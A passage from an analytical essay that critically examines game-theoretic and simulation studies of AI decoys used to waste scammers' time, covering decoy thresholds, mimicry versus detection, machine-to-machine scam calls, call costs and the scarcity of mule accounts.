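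Over most of the range, about half of the real victims the scammer reaches still pay. Decoys protect people in this model only if the scammer reaches fewer real victims or gives up. At a decoy share of 45%, a scammer who makes 1,000 contacts reaches only 550 real victims. But a scammer who makes 1,800 contacts reaches almost as many as 1,000 contacts would without decoys, and automation makes the extra contacts easy.

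The model also has no real people who would never pay, although they are the scammer's main problem in Herley's account. If 99% of real contacts didn't pay, instead of about half as in the model, a much smaller share of decoys would make the scam unprofitable. But a payment in the model is worth only 20 turns with a decoy, while $500 in the call-centre example would buy more than 40 hours of an operator's time. A larger payment would raise that share. Because the two simplifications have opposite effects, the model's threshold of 55% to 60% could be far too high or far too low for a particular scam.

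Satyam and colleagues describe the thresholds as properties of their baseline, not forecasts. They argue that the general pattern holds under any payoffs that meet four conditions. Three of these require the 150 points for obtaining an account to exceed another quantity, such as the scammer's penalty for leaving. But the decoy receives those points, so they affect how hard it pushes for an account without giving the scammer a reason to stay.

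A phone company could in principle reach a decoy share of 60% on its own network by recognising 60% of scam calls and diverting all of them to decoys. Scammers could respond by calling people on other networks. When Satyam and colleagues spread the same decoys over eight times as many contacts, the scammer's payoff per contact rose from 27.3 to 51.8 points. Defenders who act alone can therefore collect accounts but would have difficulty making scams unprofitable.

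### When the scammer's turns become cheaper

Satyam and colleagues also lowered the cost of the scammer's turns, which is the main effect of replacing an operator with a voice agent. At one eighth of the original cost, scammers stopped abandoning conversations, including those with decoys. Both sides gained from this, with the disclosure rate rising from 21.8% to 32.1% and the scammer's payoff per contact from 29.3 to 40.1.

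The rise in the disclosure rate is probably real, but the exact figures are uncertain. Each of these runs ended when the decoys obtained 50 accounts, so the rates have a margin of error of about five to seven percentage points. Three runs with the same baseline settings gave rates of about 24%, 21.8% and 16.4%.

The headline threshold of 55% to 60% also depends on talking still being expensive for the scammer. If the scammer loses about 4 points in a conversation with a decoy, an eighth of the original 32.33, and everything else stays the same, the break-even share of decoys rises from 62% to 93%. If the loss falls to a quarter of the original, roughly the difference between 20 cents and 5 cents a minute, the break-even share is 87%.

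### Who gains when both sides improve

When only the scammer improves, the disclosure rate falls from 22.9% to 2.4% as γ rises from 0 to 1. At γ = 0, an aggressive decoy that pushes for accounts succeeds in 22.9% of conversations, compared with 9.9% for a cautious decoy that never pushes. The aggressive decoy loses nearly all of this advantage by γ = 0.25, where the rates are 9.7% and 9.4%. When only the decoy improves, the disclosure rate rises to 51.8% at β = 0.75.

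Satyam and colleagues conclude that defenders win the arms race if both sides improve at the same pace. Their evidence is this series:

| Mimicry β | Detection γ | Lead of mimicry | Scammer's payoff | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 14.81 | 22.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 13.40 | 23.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 15.97 | 30.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 18.41 | 36.7% |

Mimicry is ahead in every row after the first, so the pace is not equal. A fair test would compare points where γ and β are equal, which the paper's other results allow us to estimate roughly. With γ at 0.25, the disclosure rate is 11.3% without mimicry and 30.0% with β at 0.50, which suggests about 21% at β = 0.25, slightly below the starting point of 22.9%. With γ at 0.50, the rate is 11.7% without mimicry and 36.7% with β at 0.75, which suggests about 28% at β = 0.50. When γ and β rise equally, defenders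 therefore seem to gain nothing at first and a moderate amount later. These estimates assume that the rate rises linearly between the simulated points, which it may not.

Which side benefits also depends on the order in which the model applies the two skills, detection and mimicry. At baseline, real victims produce Green signals 50 percentage points more often than decoys do. Suppose γ and β both equal x. If the model applies detection first and then lets the decoy copy the victim's new signals, the gap shrinks to 50 × (1 − x²) points. If it applies mimicry first, the gap grows to 50 × (1 + x²). At x = 0.5, the gap would be 37.5 points in the first case and 62.5 in the second.

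Satyam and colleagues define each skill separately and give no formula for combining them. In their results, mimicry raises the disclosure rate from 2.4% to 8.7% even when detection is perfect. If the simulation applied detection after mimicry, every decoy turn would produce a Red signal and mimicry could not have this effect. The simulation therefore appears to apply mimicry last, which favours the decoy.

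That order is realistic if developers can copy whatever scammers look for, but less so if scammers find a test that decoys cannot pass, such as a live video call, which the CHATTERBOX decoys could not make. Equal increases in β and γ may also take different amounts of effort, which the model does not include. For example, raising β by 0.25 might take a year of work, and raising γ by the same amount might take a week.

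Even on the published path, the scammer's payoff rises from 14.81 to 18.41 points. Defenders gain intelligence without reducing the money scammers take. When only mimicry improves, the scammer's payoff rises to 20.05. Satyam and colleagues attribute the increase to longer conversations that earn more per turn, but in their payoff table no turn earns the scammer anything. More likely, a scammer who sees fewer suspicious signals leaves fewer conversations, including those with real victims. The size of the payoffs is also uncertain, because the paper's baseline results give 28.03 points for what appears to be the same starting point.

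A scammer who leaves conversations sooner gives up fewer accounts but earns less. Against the aggressive decoy, a cautious scammer gave up an account in 9.9% of decoy conversations and earned 21.95 points per contact, while a persistent one gave up an account in 33.1% and earned 31.72 points. A scammer who can easily replace accounts should therefore be persistent, while one with few accounts has reason to be cautious.

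### Conversations between two machines

The language models in *Game of Phones*, by contrast, wrote the dialogue. The game Basta and colleagues designed starts after a detector has flagged the call, so the decoy knows it is talking to a scammer. Unlike the game of Satyam and colleagues, it doesn't represent the scammer's changing suspicion. It is also zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses.

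Basta and colleagues recorded the scammer's average score for every combination of tactics and used these averages to calculate a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. DeepSeek's model, the most successful decoy, answered with questions almost exactly as often as its equilibrium required. They conclude that decoys do better the closer they come to equilibrium.

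The paper's other results don't support that conclusion. Mixtral was closer to its equilibrium than GPT-4 on both measures, but it lost far more games. The equilibrium itself is also questionable. The scammer's score rises as card details accumulate during a call, so a tactic the decoy uses mainly at the end will look bad even if it didn't contribute to the loss.

In a real call between two voice agents, both sides can lose. At LiveKit's price, each pays about $2.87 an hour. OpenAI charges for silence as well as speech, so a pause while the decoy pretends to look for its glasses costs the defender as much as the scammer. For about $3, the defender would waste $9 to $12 of a call centre's money, plus the missed takings, if the scammer were a human operator, but only about $3 if it were another voice agent.

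Basta and colleagues estimate the language-model cost of a decoy conversation at $0.10 to $0.30 and compare it with the much larger average loss from a successful phone scam. That comparison would be right only if each conversation prevented a successful scam. A long decoy call may not prevent any scams if the scammer can start another copy of a voice agent at any time.

A decoy that recognises that it is talking to a machine therefore has little reason to stall. It should try to obtain the account number as soon as it can do so without raising suspicion. Transcription errors could make this harder. They caused most of the failures in many of the scams in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), and when two machines exchange an account number, both could make such errors.

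A scam organisation can also compare thousands of automated conversations and flag contacts that use the same wording. Satyam and colleagues treat each scammer as independent, though they acknowledge that real scammers share infrastructure and knowledge. If scammers share records, exposing one decoy could reveal many others, so a large group of similar decoys may be easier to expose than their model suggests.

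### Whether accounts stay scarce

The argument against decoys is that they waste scammers' time, but automation is removing the need for scammers to spend time on conversations. If each conversation costs almost nothing, a scammer can ignore the time lost to decoys and contact more people. The cost calculations above largely support this argument, except where the scammer pays a lot for each contact.

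A scammer still needs somewhere to receive the money. Satyam and colleagues model this with campaigns in which the scammer has 50 mule accounts and the defender has 1,000 email identities. The scammer loses an account whenever a decoy obtains it, and the defender loses an identity when a conversation breaks down. Neither side can replace its losses. The scammer ran out first in all 16 campaigns.

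The starting numbers guaranteed that outcome. At the reported disclosure rates, the decoys needed about 130 to 305 conversations to obtain 50 accounts. Even if the defender had lost an identity in every conversation, it would have had at least 695 left. The campaigns therefore don't show which side would run out first if the two stocks were closer in size.

They do show how a fixed stock of accounts can limit an automated scammer. At the original cost per turn, the scammer earned 29.3 points per contact over 758 contacts, about 22,200 in total, before the accounts ran out. At one eighth of that cost, the scammer earned 40.1 points per contact, but the accounts lasted for only 543 contacts, so the total was about 21,800. Spreading the decoys over eight times as many contacts raised the total about sevenfold.

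Real scammers can replace accounts, so the table adds the price of a new account to the scammer's losses and recalculates the decoy share at which the scammer breaks even. It uses the paper's averages and assumes that the scammer doesn't become more cautious.

| Cost of replacing a lost account | Original cost per turn | One eighth of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 93% |
| A tenth of a victim's payment | 60% | 88% |
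| A victim's whole payment | 49% | 59% |

If losing an account costs a scammer as much as one victim pays, decoys are almost as damaging to an automated scammer as to one with expensive human operators. They do little harm when an account costs almost nothing to replace, as with new cryptocurrency addresses. Bank accounts probably lie somewhere in between.

Corruption can also make bank accounts easier to replace. Deccan Chronicle's *CBI Busts International Cyber Fraud Racket in Pune; 3 Held* describes an illegal Indian call centre that laundered an estimated 30 to 40 million rupees a month. Investigators said bank officials had helped open accounts with forged identity documents. The group also moved money through cryptocurrency and hawala, an informal transfer system outside banks. Exposing one of its accounts would have disrupted this group less than it would a group that had to recruit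 a new account holder each time.

The model also assumes that an account becomes useless as soon as a decoy obtains it. At 1,000 contacts a day, the baseline campaigns used up all 50 accounts in about a day. If banks acted more slowly on the reports, the accounts would last far longer.
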